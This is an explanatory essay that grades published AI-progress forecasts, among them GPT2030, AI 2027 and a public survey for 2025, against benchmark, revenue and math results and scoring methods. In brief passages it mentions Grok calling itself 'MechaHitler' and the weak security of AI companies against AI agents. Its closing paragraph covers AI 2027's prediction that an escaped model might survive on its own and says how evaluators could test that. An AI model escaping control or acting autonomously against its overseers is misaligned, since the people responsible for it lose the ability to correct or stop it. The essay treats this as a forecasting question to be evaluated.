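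To check the forecast volume of work, suppose a company trained a model with as much computing power as Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP), and the model needed as much computing power per token as GPT-5 (1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP). Using the same amount of computing power to run the model would produce 3 to 17 million years of human-speed text. That is more than Steinhardt's median, even though the training run is less than a twentieth the size he assumed, because models have continued to need much less computing power per token than he expected. However, GPT-5 needed about 3 to 33 tokens for each token of human thought on METR's tasks, which reduces the total to between 0.1 and 6 million years of actual work.

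The autonomy entry will probably look too low by 2030, since 27 hours is already a little over three working days. For now, the forecast holds only for tasks where a program can check the result and the user can accept frequent failure.

Steinhardt gave medians, so AI should fall short of about half of his entries in 2030. With three years left, it has already reached or passed most of the entries that can be judged. These aren't independent tests, since the same investment and training methods improved AI's performance on nearly all of them, but the profile clearly underestimated progress in programming and mathematics. He gave the robot question a 40% probability, so neither outcome can show that he was wrong. Only a large set of such forecasts would show whether events he calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time.

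### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with events. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the scenario. Some of the predictions were:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
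|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score had started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

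The group's overall figure was about 65%. The group averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the details. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considered the main uncertainty to be what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

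The AI Futures Project also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025, and personal assistants struggled to find users while coding agents spread quickly. But some of these predictions were easy. For example, companies already had written specifications for their models' behaviour when AI 2027 came out. The forecast that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 may have been wrong, since xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. AI 2027 had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and the AI Futures Project could not decide how far that exception applied.

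By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had also changed the set of predictions, so progress hadn't necessarily sped up by that much. They dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the programming score had been so poor, and about computing power in late 2025.

The AI 2027 team's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the scenario, the Chinese government has also merged the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a national priority, but the team saw no sign of either. Security was also weaker than forecast. AI 2027 expected the leading company to be able to keep out well-resourced criminals by then, but the team thought OpenAI and Anthropic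 were not yet secure against AI agents.

In its own April 2026 check, FutureSearch also found China largely absent and counted this as evidence against a major Chinese role. It noted that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. For example, AI 2027 says that in May 2027 the leading company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to relax limits on how the military could use its models, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both, but a stricter grader could object that the target, punishment and year were different.

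### From a pace to a date

A pace can be turned into a new date by stretching the scenario's calendar:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace.

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and describes the step from automated coding to superintelligence as taking up the whole of 2027. January 2027 was 21 months away. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which leads to December 2027. The table applies the same calculation to other paces:

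| Pace | Start of the final step | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

The AI Futures Project then allowed for the slower growth in computing power and research staff that it expects in later years. In its February grading, this moved the whole step to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo gives the method little weight. In August, the method suggested that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, but he moved his own median only one month earlier, to November 2027.

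A short delay can still be large relative to the time forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind the scenario. A reader replied that August was four months after publication, so progress was 20% to 25% slower than the scenario. If that ratio held, events the scenario places in late 2027 would come most of a year late.

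How closely progress has matched the pace of AI 2027 depends on which projection it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, or roughly on schedule. The same measured growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve that AI 2027 originally displayed, or about a third slower, but that curve contained an error.

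When progress is measured as a pace, a low starting point can also look like slow growth. The AI Futures Project marked AI 2027 down on how much AI speeds up software research, mainly because it now thinks the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than it had believed. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the one it had first made for the start of the scenario. The later growth may have been about as fast as predicted, but from a lower level. AI Futures said it wrote AI 2027 before METR published its experiment, in which AI slowed developers down, and that it wished it had better estimates.

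By late 2026, the measures of progress against AI 2027 differed so much that their average tells us little. The scenario's coding curve implied an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of the year. The best public models have reached only 27 hours, even at 50% success. But in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by an amount that AI 2027 had not expected for another five months. Their calculation relies on an assessment, and METR warned that much of the evidence in it had several plausible interpretations. If the calculation is right, AI's effect on the speed of progress, which matters most for the scenario's later dates, is ahead of schedule while the coding benchmark is behind, so stretching the whole timeline by a single factor would be wrong for both.

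### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecasts were:

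| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
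| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting values were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the programming score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24%, so forecasters who took o3 into account had much less further improvement to predict.

The largest benchmark error was on hacking. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations that some respondents gave. Some judged the test hard without extrapolating the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

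The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true starting total was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. The forecast for public concern was too high, as it had been in AI 2027. People who follow AI closely seem to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, though the survey question is a crude measure, since someone who fears losing a job to AI might name the economy as the country's biggest problem.

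The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose. A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

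(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.26.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the respondents did. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but this result is much less impressive than the benchmark forecasts. The poor score came mainly from the weapons question, on which respondents had underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

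### Which forecasters did best

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups, including his own. Todd writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

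Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027 was also too low, projecting revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

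The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend. He had also misread low benchmark scores. While a score is low, it tends to grow by a constant factor, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% is more likely to reach 20% than 12%.

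The AI Digest's respondents did much better than the LEAP panel on FrontierMath. Their median for the end of 2025 was 40%, already more than Todd expected a year later. Many of them worked in AI or followed it closely. But within that group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Knowing the field and its recent trends seems to have helped more than believing that transformative AI is close.

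The superforecasters' background helps explain their poor showing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that they earned the title in geopolitical tournaments. Forecasters who expect little change in geopolitics are often right. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

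Nearly all of the technical questions depended on whether the fast trend that began in 2024 would continue, so the ranking is closer to the result of one test than of a dozen separate ones. The trend did continue, and everyone who expected it to scored well on many questions at once. If progress had returned to the earlier pace, the cautious groups would probably have outscored them on the same questions.

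AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard seems to contradict Todd, but the two use different standards. The Ledger selects the most prominent claims and counts any that miss their deadline as failures, while Todd treats a prediction that comes true a year late as roughly right. By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five of the 12 predictions it was tracking, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The four failures included predictions by company leaders that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The boldest company forecast, Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027, is not due yet. Redwood Research put the chance of that happening at about 6%.

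### What a score can and can't show

Graders can only check a forecast against what someone has measured, and AI tends to be best at the tasks that are easiest to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. He thinks the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. By these estimates, grading an autonomy forecast on the easy-to-check tasks would give a horizon 40 to 60 times longer than grading it on ordinary tasks inside AI companies.

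The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It published its numbers, chose the less flattering average, and admitted the error in its graph, so there is little sign that it graded leniently. But its members decided which predictions to count and how to group them, and those decisions moved the result from 65% to 84%. An outside grader would have to make the same choices, but without a reputation at stake.

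Most of these comparisons also score only the median, although a risk scenario depends on unlikely outcomes too. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have made more than half of them right. He found similar overconfidence on every question, even though the instructions allowed any range from 0 to 100.

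A forecast's accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence of its accuracy for 2030, because errors in a growth rate compound. Before GPT2030, Cotra and Davidson had forecast AI progress from spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quoted Scott Alexander as saying that those forecasts were close on spending and prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. At those rates, the forecast improvement is a factor of 1.3 instead of 3 after one year, and about 4 instead of 243 after five. Checking only the spending forecast would not have revealed the error.

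Accuracy in AI 2027's first two years is weak evidence for its later forecasts, which depend on AI automating research. Conditional forecasts, such as "if such a system exists, how likely is a catastrophe?", are even less like the forecasts that have a track record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now match top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to conditional ones.

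Forecasts of persuasion have hardly been tested. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey gave a median 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating to "high", but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the forecast could not be checked. Steinhardt wrote that GPT2030 could become a superhuman manipulator, but gave no probability or test. AI has since beaten elite debaters in text conversations, which could support his forecast, though the effect fades, which could count against it. The closest thing to an assessment is Kokotajlo's comment, about a scenario he wrote in 2021, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

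The record on planning is no better. Steinhardt only assumed it, so there is no forecast to grade. The survey's autonomy question recorded a change in OpenAI's own rating, and METR's time horizon mostly measures work towards a goal someone else has set. AI 2027 makes one prediction that evaluators could check soon, which is that by January 2027 a model like Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. A real test would need a network whose defenders were looking for the model, and enough time for the model's plan to go wrong.
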